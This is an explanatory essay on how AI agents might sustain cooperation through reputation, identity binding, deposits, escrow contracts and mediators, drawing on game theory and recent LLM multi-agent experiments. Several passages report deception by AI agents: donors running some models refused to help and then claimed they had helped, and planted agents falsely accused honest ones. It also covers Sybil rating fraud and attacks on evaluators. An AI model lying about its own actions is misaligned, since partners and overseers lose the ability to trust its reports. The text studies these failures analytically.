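Zhu and colleagues also tested a market in which six sellers could save money by supplying poor goods and six buyers could post reviews. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. With GPT-4o mini, sellers supplied high-quality goods only 13 per cent of the time even with reviews.

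To test resistance to cheats, the researchers added an agent that never helped and never posted messages. The other agents helped it less as it took part in more dealings. The researchers then added two agents that never helped but praised each other and accused honest agents of cheating. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than these two because they checked the public messages against their own experience. Honest agents can easily outnumber two liars, but a developer could create many more.

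Letting donors post reports about themselves did more harm. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini stayed cooperative and almost always told the truth. But cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent with Llama, from 73 to 22 per cent with Kimi-K2 and from 69 per cent to zero with Qwen. Donors using these three models often refused to help and then claimed that they had helped. Zhu and colleagues consider the system robust because most models still cooperated, but the three failures matter as much as the successes to a partner that can't choose which models it will meet.

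### Reputation over generations

Vallinder and Hughes had earlier studied whether agents would develop cooperative norms as better-performing agents replaced the rest. Twelve agents played a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. After 12 rounds, the six richest survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

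The researchers told each donor how much the recipient had given in its previous turn as donor, how much its partner in that turn had given before that, and so on, up to three steps back. Donors therefore did not have to rely on gossip, and they had enough information to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one.

In each run, all the agents used the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average earnings rose strongly over the generations, while GPT-4o's declined and Gemini 1.5 Flash's showed little lasting improvement. When donors could see only one step back, cooperation grew less with Claude, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. This suggests some strategies depended on information about the recipient's own partners.

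Even with Claude, only three of the five runs succeeded. First-generation agents gave away an average of 50 to 54 per cent of their resources in those three runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population may end in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. Five runs are too few to establish this, but the theory of group games also predicts tipping points, where agents' initial reputations determine whether cooperation spreads or collapses.

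In another version of the experiment, donors could spend some of their wealth to destroy twice that amount of a recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06 per cent of encounters and became richer on average. Gemini agents used it in 14 per cent and became much poorer.

It is unclear how much of Claude's improvement came from selection. New agents might have written more generous strategies than the ones they read, regardless of which agents had survived. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge this possibility, and *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how to test for it. An arithmetic experiment in that paper included a control group in which agents were replaced at random. Accuracy in that group rose from 38 to 67 per cent without selection, although the change was not statistically significant with only ten runs.

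The ranking of models has not held in later work either. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, whereas OpenAI's GPT-4o came last in the earlier study. The two studies used different games, so the later result is not a failed replication. Zúñiga Bolívar also cites work by Willis and colleagues with hundreds of agents, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark that puts different models together, found large differences in how well various mechanisms sustain cooperation.

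### Whether a shared norm must come first

A reputation system needs agents to know what a record means. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, nobody told the agents what the digits meant, while in the other, all of them knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. The table gives the percentage of dealings in which donors helped.

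| Model | Digits, no agreed meaning | Digits, agreed meaning | Full messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 20 | 99 | 98 |
| Kimi-K2 | 3 | 56 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 36 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 87 | 100 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10 | 81 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26 | 47 | 60 |

For o4-mini, agreeing on the meaning of one digit accounted for almost all of the difference between failure and success. Without that agreement, one donor refused to give because it reasoned that signals nobody could interpret would bring it no future help. The two DeepSeek models did well without an agreed meaning, which suggests that agents can sometimes arrive at a convention on their own. This may have been easier because 1 is a natural choice for approval and agents running on the same model are likely to make the same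 guess.

Full messages seem to work without an agreed code because ordinary language already contains one. Zhu and colleagues caution that the models probably learned human ideas about reputation and punishment from their training data, so the agents started with much of the norm, and the experiment doesn't show reputation arising without one.

Agents from different developers might follow different norms, as the lone Llama agent may have in the restaurant game in *When Agents Lie*. A public record of broken promises would be of limited use to agents that disagree about what counts as a promise.

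## Who is bound when an agent can be copied, reset or replaced

Suppose agents agree on what counts as a broken promise, and B has a public record of a hundred honest swaps. That record helps A only if whatever made those swaps succeed will also be at work in the next one. With a human trader the question hardly arises, because the person who made the earlier promises also owns the name and suffers if it loses its value. With an AI agent, four different things could carry the promise:

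- The running instance. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, define this as a model set up for a particular user, with its own history, tools and memory.
- The model, which thousands of instances may share.
- The account, meaning the name to which partners attach the record.
- The principal, who can replace any of the other three.

### Coming back under a new name

Suppose B keeps both pallets and returns the next day under a new name. The instance, the model and the principal are the same, but the bad record stays with the old account. This is an identity reset, and if B loses nothing by it, a record attached only to the account does not bind anyone.

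Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem with internet forums and auction sites in mind. In their model, each member of a large population plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner in each period. The payoffs are those of the pallet swap with 1 subtracted from each, so the swap's numbers can stand in for them. Everyone can see the full history of every name. In each period a fraction α of the members leave and newcomers replace them, so a member takes part in 1/α swaps on average.

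If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate in equilibrium by refusing only those who misbehaved in the previous period. But if agents can change names freely, B can cheat in every swap, take a new name each time and earn 3 instead of 2.

Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established agent in good standing, the newcomer ships, but the established agent keeps its pallet with probability *q*. Two newcomers ship to each other, as do two established agents. Nobody can tell a new arrival from a cheat that has changed its name, so a returning cheat is treated as a newcomer again.

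Cheating gains B 1. If B is still in the market in the next period, which has probability 1 − α, it returns as a newcomer. It then meets an established agent with probability 1 − α and, if that agent collects dues, gets 0 instead of 2. It also misses the chance to collect an extra 1 from a newcomer, which it would have met with probability α. The expected cost of returning is therefore *q*[2(1 − α) + α], or *q*(2 − α), and cheating brings no gain as long as

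*q*(1 − α)(2 − α) ≥ 1.

If agents take part in ten swaps on average, established agents must collect dues in about 58 per cent of their meetings with newcomers. Average earnings drop only from 2 to about 1.95 per swap, because each honest agent is a newcomer only once. The system works less well for short-lived agents. If they average fewer than about 2.6 swaps, they earn more by cheating even when established agents collect dues every time.

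Friedman and Resnick proved that, in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than one in which newcomers owe dues to established agents. Members could trust newcomers and agree to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats, but then one mistake would end cooperation for everybody. Any arrangement that survives mistakes must let established agents earn enough more than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping. Dues create this gap with little overall loss, because the established agent gains 1 when the newcomer loses 2. Therefore, if agents can freely take new names, even honest newcomers must face distrust. Strangers who traded playing cards online had already discovered this, and made the one without a reputation send the card first.

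### When a reputation is worth cashing in

In that model, a cheat can never take more than one pallet at a time. In a real market, a good record attracts larger orders, so an agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) worked out in *Tempting the Agent* when the extra gain from stealing outweighs the extra loss.

In their model, an agent's average rating and the length of its record determine how much business, *v*, customers entrust to it in each period. An honest agent earns a fee *f* on each dollar of business. A cheat takes a share θ of the business instead, pays a cost κ to re-establish itself, and starts again with a poor record. The agent gives the next period a weight of β relative to the present one. If the market requires no deposit, the agent cheats when

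θ*v* − κ + β*V*(new) > *fv* + β*V*(kept).

*V*(new) is the value of an agent's future business if it starts again, and *V*(kept) is the value of that business if the agent keeps its reputation, minus what it spends on good service.

Suppose reputations change so slowly that an honest agent's business stays at *v* per period and a restarted agent's stays small. If the fee rate is *f*, the honest agent's present and future fees are worth *fv*/(1 − β). In their basic example, Gatta and colleagues set the fee at 6 per cent and the share of business a cheat can take at 70 per cent. If the largest possible volume is $100,000 per period, starting again costs $5,000 and the new identity gets $1,000 of business per period. With a β of 0.9, staying honest is worth 0.6*v*. Cheating is worth 0.7*v*, minus the $5,000 cost of starting again, plus $540 in future fees under the new identity.

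| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $18,000 | $16,540 |
| $44,600 | $26,760 | $26,760 |
| $80,000 | $48,000 | $51,540 |

Above $44,600, the agent does better by cheating, so the agents with the best reputations are the most worrying. Temptation grows with reputation whenever θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β), that is, when a cheat can take more from each dollar of business than that business would ever bring in fees. Here θ is 0.7 and *f*/(1 − β) is 0.6. If β is 0.95 instead of 0.9, the future fees are worth 1.2 and honesty is better at every volume. A modest change in patience therefore reverses the result, and the values used here are assumptions, not market measurements.

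Raising the cost of starting again from $5,000 to about $10,540 would also make cheating unprofitable, even at the full volume of $100,000. But this simplified calculation assumes that a cheat can't quickly rebuild its record. If it could, starting again would be more attractive.

Gatta and colleagues also considered cheats that keep their old name and accept a lower rating. Cheating generally benefited these agents in more situations than it did agents that had to start from nothing. A long record can protect a cheat, because one broken promise after 999 kept ones still leaves a success rate of 99.9 per cent. A rating system that only averages past conduct could therefore be weaker than one that removes a cheat's whole record after a serious breach.

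### Many names with one operator

An operator can also use new names to build a false record. It registers several agents, has them praise one another, and then offers the best-rated one to strangers. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. In the gossip experiment by Zhu and colleagues, lying agents did little harm with most models, but there were only two of them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Moltbook had more than 1.5 million agents, but the investigators could identify only about 17,000 human principals. Running many agents is not itself fraud, but a partner that counts 50 recommendations needs to know whether they come from 50 principals or one.

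The best evidence on false records comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026 and soon spread to others. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another stores customers' ratings of each agent. The standard also describes a registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched one on the main networks by May.

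Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
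| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Of more than 170,000 registered agents, only around 12,000 seemed to work. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but the rule applies to blockchain addresses, so an owner can get around it by opening another address. Ratings also rarely came with evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. On Ethereum, the suspicious reviewers affected only about a quarter of the rated agents, so the figures there are less bad than they look. On the other two blockchains, a partner could learn almost nothing from the ratings.

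A single rating can be enough to mislead. According to *AgentValve* (2026), one top score would lift the median rated agent on each blockchain above a trust threshold of 90. An agent that pays anyone above the threshold could then lose any amount, because the rating system doesn't limit payments. *AgentValve* proposes a limit based on how much honest agents will risk on a whole group of connected names. If they will risk $500 on the group, its limit stays at $500 even if it adds a thousand new names that praise one another.

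### A new model under an old name

An update changes the agent but keeps its name and record, the opposite of an identity reset. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) notes that the usual reputation methods assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replaced code or drifting behaviour.

This matters more when the gain from trade is small. Suppose B kept 99 per cent of its promises under its old model, and A fears that B might never ship under the new one. With the swap's usual payoffs, A should still ship unless it puts the chance of this above about 49 per cent. If the other firm's pallet were worth only 1.25, A would need 80 per cent confidence, and the limit would fall to about 19 per cent.

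A principal could build a record with a careful, expensive model and then switch to a cheap one. Partners have reason to fear this, since some of the models that Shi and colleagues tested broke their word far more often than others. Partners could respond by treating every updated agent as a newcomer, but then a principal that installed a better model would have to earn their trust again. To avoid that, it might keep the worse model or hide the update.

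A better approach might be to divide B's record into evidence of ability and evidence of bad faith. B's ability to place an order correctly depends mainly on its model and tools, so evidence of ability should count for less when they change. Whether B tries to cheat also depends on its instructions, which come from the principal, so evidence of bad faith should still count against the principal after every update. The division can't be exact, because models given the same instructions also differ in how readily they break commitments.

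Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can sell along with the agent's record. The owner can also replace the file that describes the agent. The blockchain logs both events, so a careful partner could check for them. But an operator can install a new model behind the same service address without selling the token or replacing the file.

### A thousand copies with one record

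If thousands of instances run on the same model with the same tools, pooling their records gives partners far more evidence about the model's ability than any single instance could. But Chan and colleagues point out that instances can have different users and behave differently, which may justify treating them separately. Suppose 990 copies always keep their promises and ten have instructions to cheat. The pooled record is 99 per cent, so partners who rely on it will trust the ten cheats too. If partners instead refuse all thousand after a few broken promises, they punish 990 honest agents for instructions that other principals gave.

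When all the copies belong to one principal, a shared record seems to deter cheating by one copy far more than cheating by all of them at once. Suppose there are a thousand copies and each expects nine more swaps. If one copy cheats and partners then refuse all thousand, the principal gains 1 and loses 9,000. If all thousand cheat on the same evening, before anyone can update the record, the principal gains 1,000 and loses 9,000, the same ratio as for a single agent.

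Temporary copies are more dangerous. An agent with nine swaps ahead of it could earn a good record, make a thousand copies of itself for one evening of deals with strangers, and break its promise in every deal. It would gain 1,000 and lose only the 9 it would have made from its future swaps. To prevent this, a limit would have to cover the total of all outstanding promises that rely on the same record, not just the size of each deal, so partners would need to be able to find out what the other copies have promised.

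### What the proposed remedies establish

Chan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of identity infrastructure: agent IDs, identity binding and certification. Others have proposed charging for entry or limiting what new agents can do. Each of these measures gives an agent's partner a different kind of assurance.

| Remedy | What a partner learns or gains | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
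| Agent ID | Which instance it is dealing with, and which information belongs to that instance | Whether the information is true |
| Identity binding | Which person or company stands behind the agent | How the agent will behave |
| Certification | That someone has checked a property, such as which tools the agent can use | Whether the property survives an update |
| Entry fee or deposit | That a new name costs something | Whether the amount deters a rich operator |
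| Limits that loosen with the record | A bound on its losses from a newcomer | Whether the agent will cheat once the limit is high |

Identity binding is the most important of these when the operator acts in bad faith. It means verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its owner. Other agents in a market could then ignore praise an agent receives from names belonging to its own principal, and an injured partner would have somebody to sue. Identity binding is less useful against honest mistakes, and an operator that can cheaply set up new companies might still escape its record.

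Certification handles updates better, because the issuer can revoke a certificate. If the certificate named a particular model version, a partner would know that a new version needed its own check.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes limits that loosen as an agent's record grows. Agents with little reputation would face caps on the value of their transactions and compulsory oversight, while established agents would work with little intervention. A sudden fall in an agent's reputation would automatically cancel its permissions. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build up its record by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks.

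The model in *Tempting the Agent* suggests a further danger, since looser limits let an agent steal more. In the worked example, raising an agent's cap from $40,000 to $50,000 would make cheating more profitable than honesty. A good record would justify the higher cap only if something else, such as the cost of starting again, rose with it.

According to Friedman and Resnick, starting small also wastes more than collecting dues, because nobody else receives what the newcomer loses. But their model treats reputation only as an incentive to behave well. It leaves out that small early deals also show whether an agent can deliver before much is at stake.

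### Identity systems in use in 2026

ERC-8004 gives an agent a lasting entry on a blockchain but doesn't establish who controls the agent. Payment companies come closer to identity binding. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The merchant, its bank and the cardholder's bank can see that an agent made the purchase, and the card account links the purchase to a customer. Visa and the payment company Stripe launched similar services at about the same time. These schemes cover only card purchases, not promises between agents in general.

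An agent can identify itself to a website with a standard called Web Bot Auth. It can also carry verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about the agent that a partner can check. Reid and colleagues consider the credential technology mature, but found no widely trusted organisation that issues credentials to agents. They point out that websites once had an equivalent problem with secure connections, and that an organisation called Let's Encrypt solved it by issuing free certificates automatically.

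Revoking credentials is also an unsolved problem. Without a central provider, nobody can reliably tell every potential partner that a credential has been revoked. Current systems therefore use credentials that expire quickly, which is inconvenient for agents that run for months. Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that both resisted false identities and gave agents enough reason to report bad experiences.

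### Privacy and honest newcomers

Permanent names also make it easier to track people's activity. Friedman and Resnick mention support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to reveal who they were. A manufacturer might also want to hide its purchases from competitors. Chan and colleagues therefore stress that an agent can be bound to a legal identity without making that identity public. A trusted intermediary could hold the identity and release it only for legal action, or could confirm that a real person is responsible without revealing who.

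Friedman and Resnick showed that even the intermediary need not know which name belongs to whom. They compared their method to an envelope lined with carbon paper:

1. A participant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in the envelope and signs the outside.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and confirms that this person has not asked for a name before.
3. The intermediary signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature on to the letter.
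4. The participant takes out the letter, which now carries a certified name that the intermediary has never seen.

Encryption can do the same electronically. Each person gets only one such name for each market, so agents can trust newcomers that use one and refuse those that don't, which removes the need for dues. The intermediary might still guess who owns a name that appears just after a request, so participants should wait before using theirs.

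For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to principals, since one firm may have good reasons to run many agents. Someone must also verify that each principal is unique. Reid and colleagues note that the usual checks rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and are hard to do at scale.

Entry fees avoid these checks but keep out people with less money. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, participants expect ten deals each, and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. To stop a rich participant from cheating and returning, the fee would have to be about 111 times what a poor participant gains from one deal. That is far more than poor participants could gain from ten deals, so they would stay out.

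Credentials can create a similar barrier. Commercial platforms can issue them to the agents they host but have little reason to issue them to agents that other people run. A small manufacturer that runs its own purchasing agent may therefore have no accepted way to show who it is. If other agents distrust unverified names, the manufacturer will have to accept worse terms than a competitor on a large platform, even if it has never broken a promise.

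## Contracts, deposits and mediators

A small manufacturer whose purchasing agent has no track record and no accepted credential can still offer a partner a deposit, which the manufacturer loses if the agent breaks its word. Because a binding device like this changes the payoffs, the partner doesn't need to know whether the agent is honest, which model it runs on or whether the two will trade again, as long as the partner knows the device will work as described.

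### How large a deposit must be

If A ships, B earns 2 by shipping and 3 by keeping its pallet, so breaking the promise gains B 1. Suppose B leaves a deposit *D* with somebody both firms trust, and loses it with probability *q* if it cheats. Cheating then earns 3 − *qD* on average, so it brings no gain as long as

*qD* ≥ 1.

If every breach comes to light, a deposit of 1 is enough. If only 80 per cent do, B must put down 1.25.

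Whoever judges the breach may also punish honest agents by mistake. If an honest agent loses its deposit with probability *f*, keeping the promise earns 2 − *fD*, and the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*)*D* ≥ 1.

With *q* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, the deposit must be at least about 1.43 to deter cheating. At that minimum, wrong verdicts cost an honest agent about 0.14 per swap on average, out of a gain from trade of 1. In general, the smallest deposit that deters cheating costs an honest agent an average of *f*/(*q* − *f*) per swap. If the judge is so poor that *f* is more than half of *q*, this cost exceeds the gain from trade, and the firms are better off not trading, whatever the size of the deposit.

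Agents that fail by accident lose their deposits too. With the same numbers, the agent that keeps only 61 per cent of its 50-step promises would lose about 0.53 per swap. That loss gives its principal a reason to fix the agent's errors or to promise less, though the deposit itself does not prevent them.

Deposits must also grow with the amount at stake. *D* would have to be about 14.3 for an order ten times the usual size, and an agent with a hundred ordinary promises outstanding would have to lock up 143. In *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed design for an economy of agents, each agent locks up a registration stake, by default 1,000 units, for as long as it is active, and puts down a separate stake for each task. The registration stake doesn't grow with the agent's promises, so an agent might gain 2,000 by cheating many partners at once and lose only 1,000 of registration stake. The agent also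 gets this stake back if it leaves with no unfinished work, so the stake deters only breaches discovered before it leaves.

A deposit compensates the injured partner only if the partner receives it. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) therefore combines deposits with insurance. A third party or a program holds the client's fee in escrow until the job is settled. The agent doing the work asks an underwriter to assess the risk and locks up collateral. If the agent fails in a way the policy covers, such as by making an unauthorised transfer, it can lose the collateral, and the client can claim a payout. But compensation gives clients a reason to report failures that never happened.

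### Money held by a program

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out automatically when preset conditions are met. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that agents need smart contracts because nobody can take an agent to court. In its example, one agent hires another to do a computation and deposits the payment in the contract, which releases the money after checking a cryptographic proof that the work is complete. The contract serves as agreement, escrow and court. But a client who knows the identity of an agent's principal can still sue the principal, and few kinds of work come with such a proof.

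Smart contracts work best when everything the parties promise is already on the blockchain. If A and B were swapping digital tokens, a contract could collect both tokens and then either exchange or return them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, calls this atomic settlement. Neither firm could end up with both tokens, so there would be no dilemma and no need for a deposit. With pallets, the contract can't check whether the goods arrived and must rely on somebody's report.

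Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, proposed a standard escrow contract for jobs that agents do for one another. It dates from February 2026 and is still a draft. A typical job has five steps:

1. The client creates the job and names a provider, an evaluator and a deadline.
2. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract.
3. The provider submits its work.
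4. The evaluator either approves the work, which pays the provider, or rejects it, which refunds the client.
5. If the evaluator hasn't decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client.

The client can't withdraw its money once the provider has started work, and the provider collects only if the evaluator approves. But the client can name itself as evaluator, take the work, reject it and get its money back. Even with an independent evaluator, a provider that delivered on time can go unpaid if the evaluator does nothing until the deadline.

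The provider doesn't put down a deposit. In the public discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer promoting a separate bond scheme objected that a bad agent risks nothing worse than not getting paid. In one of the standard's own examples, the client could lose far more than the fee. The client hires an agent to convert $1,000 from one digital currency to another for $5. An add-on program forwards the $1,000 to the provider, which must hand over the converted money before it can submit the job. If the provider keeps the $1,000, the client gets back the $5 fee, but nothing in the example returns the $1,000.

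Some payment systems that agents use in 2026 have no escrow. The x402 protocol settles each payment immediately and has no procedure for disputes, which suits tiny payments for data better than large jobs. According to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, the foundation that maintains x402 began work in July 2026 with Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google among its founding members. Google's AP2 protocol does support escrow, according to *SoK*, and a system from Virtuals Protocol has an evaluator agent check the work before the money is released.

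The law firm Fenwick notes in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that payment protocols also have to establish whether a user authorised an agent to pay. Proof of authorisation protects the user's money from the user's own agent, but it doesn't show whether the other agent did the work. The news site CryptoSlate calls escrow "the missing primitive". *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) reproduces a February 2026 post in which an agent announced its own escrow protocol, with arbitrators who would stake collateral, though the post is no evidence that the system worked.

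### Who decides whether an agent kept its promise

Two firms can usually settle whether a pallet arrived by checking the carrier's receipt, but they can disagree in good faith about whether a market report was thorough. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best at writing software, partly because other programs can check the result and errors show up quickly. They struggle most in fields such as law, where only a qualified practitioner can check the work. Agents may therefore fail most often at the jobs where it is hardest to prove that they failed.

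Cryptography can't fill this gap on its own. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft procedure for disputes between agents, treats the validity of a cryptographic proof as a separate question from whether a party fulfilled its contract. For example, a proof might show that B sent a particular file at noon, but not that the file contained what A had ordered.

An evaluator could ask several language models to judge the work. A developer reported a test of this kind in the discussion of *ERC-8183*. Two models approved a piece of work and a third found the evidence insufficient, so the system rejected it. How strict to be depends on both kinds of error. Suppose each model is right 90 per cent of the time and the models make their mistakes independently. With the swap's payoffs, the possible rules compare as follows:

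| Rule for approval | Good work rejected (*f*) | Bad work rejected (*q*) | Smallest deposit | Average cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model approves | 10% | 90% | 1.25 | 0.13 |
| At least two of three approve | 2.8% | 97.2% | 1.06 | 0.03 |
| All three approve | 27.1% | 99.9% | 1.37 | 0.37 |

The strictest rule catches almost every cheat, but honest agents lose more than a third of their gain from trade under it. Using three models is no better than using one if they all make the same mistakes.

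Evaluators can also be corrupt. *SoK* describes four attacks:

- A provider bribes the evaluator.
- An attacker registers many evaluators so that clients are likely to pick one of them.
- One party secretly runs both the provider and the evaluator.
- An attacker sees an evaluator's assignment on its way to the blockchain and gets its own evaluator in first.

Evaluators could put down deposits too. In the *ERC-8183* discussion, a supporter of this idea argued that an evaluator must stand to lose more than it could gain from corruption, and that random assignment would stop clients from choosing a friendly one. Suppose a job pays $1,000 and a corrupt verdict is detected one time in five. The provider would pay a bribe of up to $1,000, so a lone evaluator needs a deposit of at least $5,000. With a panel of seven that decides by majority, the provider would have to split the bribe among four,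 so deposits of $1,250 each would be enough, although the total would rise to $8,750. Somebody still has to judge the evaluators, so their deposits help only if a corrupt verdict is easier to recognise than bad work.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a system that would treat work as good unless the client challenges it within a set period, so most jobs would never be judged. The provider puts down a stake, and a client who challenges the work must post a bond of the same size. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it.

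Suppose the winner takes the loser's money, and the panel upholds 80 per cent of genuine complaints and 10 per cent of false ones. A genuine complaint then earns the client 0.8*D* − 0.2*D* = 0.6*D* on average, and a false one loses it 0.9*D* − 0.1*D* = 0.8*D*. Without the matching bond, a false complaint would earn 0.1*D* at no risk. But disputes take effort. With a deposit of 1.43, a genuine complaint earns about 0.86 on average, so a client won't complain if gathering evidence would take more than 0.86 worth of effort, and a provider that knows this can cheat safely.

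### Attacks on the device itself

People have used smart contracts to trade large sums for years, so there is a record of what goes wrong. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) uses this record to question how well commitments between AI agents would hold up.

On a blockchain, an operator decides the order in which transactions take effect. It can see pending transactions, simulate their results and insert its own just before them (called front-running) or just after them. For example, if it sees a large purchase that will push up a price, it can buy first and sell to the buyer at the higher price. The buyer loses money even though the contracts work exactly as written.

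Designers can give users confidence in a device either by building in cryptographic proof that every step is correct or by watching for violations and punishing them. According to Sun and colleagues, most systems in 2023 relied on punishment because proofs were complex and resource-intensive. They warn that punishment fails when a rare opportunity is worth far more than the usual penalty, and cite incidents in which attackers exploited such an imbalance, causing a $20 million loss. A deposit of 1.43 would fail in the same way if one of the pallets held goods worth 100.

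An agent can also attack the information that a contract receives. It can misreport the facts on which payment depends, or flood the network so that other agents' commitments never arrive. The contract then runs exactly as written, but on false or incomplete information.

### Paying for cooperation

A contract can reward cooperation as well as punish cheating. Suppose the two firms agree that any firm that ships its pallet collects 1.5 from the other. The payoffs of the swap become:

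| | B ships | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| A ships | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| A keeps | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Shipping is now the better choice whatever the other firm does. When both ship, the two payments cancel out, so the contract changes the firms' behaviour without moving any money between them. But it needs a reliable report of who shipped and a way to collect from a firm that didn't.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied contracts that set no price on particular actions. Each player keeps a share *s* of whatever it earns and gives the rest to the others. In the swap, shipping costs a firm 1 and brings its partner 2. After sharing, the shipping firm gives up *s* and gets back 2(1 − *s*), so shipping is the better choice when

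*s* < 2/3.

Each firm must therefore hand over more than a third of its earnings. In their own example, the limit is three quarters, because cooperation brings the partner 3. If both players cooperate, they give each other equal amounts, so neither loses by sharing.

How much firms can keep while still having a reason to ship depends on who shares with whom. Suppose ten firms stand in a ring and each can ship a pallet only to the next. If every firm splits the earnings it gives up equally among the other nine, shipping is worthwhile only if firms keep less than about 18 per cent of their earnings. If each firm shares only with the one that ships to it, firms can keep up to two thirds, as in the two-firm case.

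A sharing contract is easier to write for complicated work because it doesn't need to list every possible action. But the partners must be able to see each other's earnings, since a partner that hides income owes less. Willis and colleagues don't settle how to enforce the contract, but suggest courts, smart contracts or readable programs.

### Letting a mediator decide

With a deposit, B can still keep its pallet and pay the penalty, but a mediator can make the decision in B's place. Suppose a third party offers to place the firms' shipping orders and publishes its rule in advance. It ships both pallets if both firms delegate to it, but if only one does, it keeps that firm's pallet in the warehouse.

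If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating too and at most 1 otherwise. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator keeps A's pallet, which is what A would have done anyway. So A never does worse by delegating than by deciding for itself. The mediator also removes the obstacle to a conditional promise, which was that neither firm could see the other's decision that evening.

The firms must trust the mediator to follow its published rule, and must be unable to cancel its orders afterwards. Sun and colleagues show how a mediator could be bribed, using the example of two cars at a junction. The mediator chooses at random which car should go first, and each car's average payoff is about 4.3. A car that always went first would get 7, so its owner could pay the mediator up to about 2.7 per crossing to choose it every time. The other car's owner would struggle to prove the bribe, because a run of favourable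 choices could be luck.

Sun and colleagues also consider mediators that certify which program an agent runs, so the agent can keep its code private. Such a mediator could take bribes for false certificates at little risk, because no single agent would have the evidence to expose it. They cite the antitrust case over Google's advertising auctions as a warning that even a long-term reputation may not keep a central operator honest.

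### Proving which program is running

Technical proof could replace some of this trust in a certifier. There are two main methods. With trusted hardware, a processor takes a digital fingerprint of the program loaded into a protected area and signs it with a key built into the chip. A partner can compare that fingerprint with that of a program it has already read or tested. With a cryptographic proof, the operator publishes a fingerprint of its model and attaches a proof to each answer, showing that this model produced it from a particular input. The partner can check the proof without seeing the model's weights.

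| Method | What it can show | What a partner must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | That a chip loaded a particular program | The chip's maker, and that nobody has broken into the chip |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model turned this input into this answer | That the input was true |

The computation that proofs require has limited their use. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that existing methods could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and made each run take 10 to 20 times as long. Those figures are old, but GPT-2 was already small by 2023. Trusted hardware adds less computation because the chip runs the program normally and only has to certify what it ran.

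Neither method shows that the program actually makes the decision. B's firm could run an honest program on a trusted chip, show A the result, and let a different program place the shipping order. To prevent this, the warehouse could accept only orders signed with a key that never leaves the protected area. For a short program such as DupocBot, this would provide the exchange of code that the theory of program games assumes, at least for the shipping order.

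With a language model, A could use the proof to confirm that it faces the same model it tested earlier, which would help it detect unannounced updates. The proof would not show whether the model had recognised the test. *SoK* also suggests using trusted hardware to show that evaluators are independent. But separate machines can belong to one owner, so a client would still need to know who controlled each machine.

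### Comparing the mechanisms

*CoopEval*, presented at a major machine-learning conference in 2026, tested repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts on the same models and games. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning switched on and one without, which they counted as six models. The prompts told every model to maximise its own points. The models faced four dilemmas:

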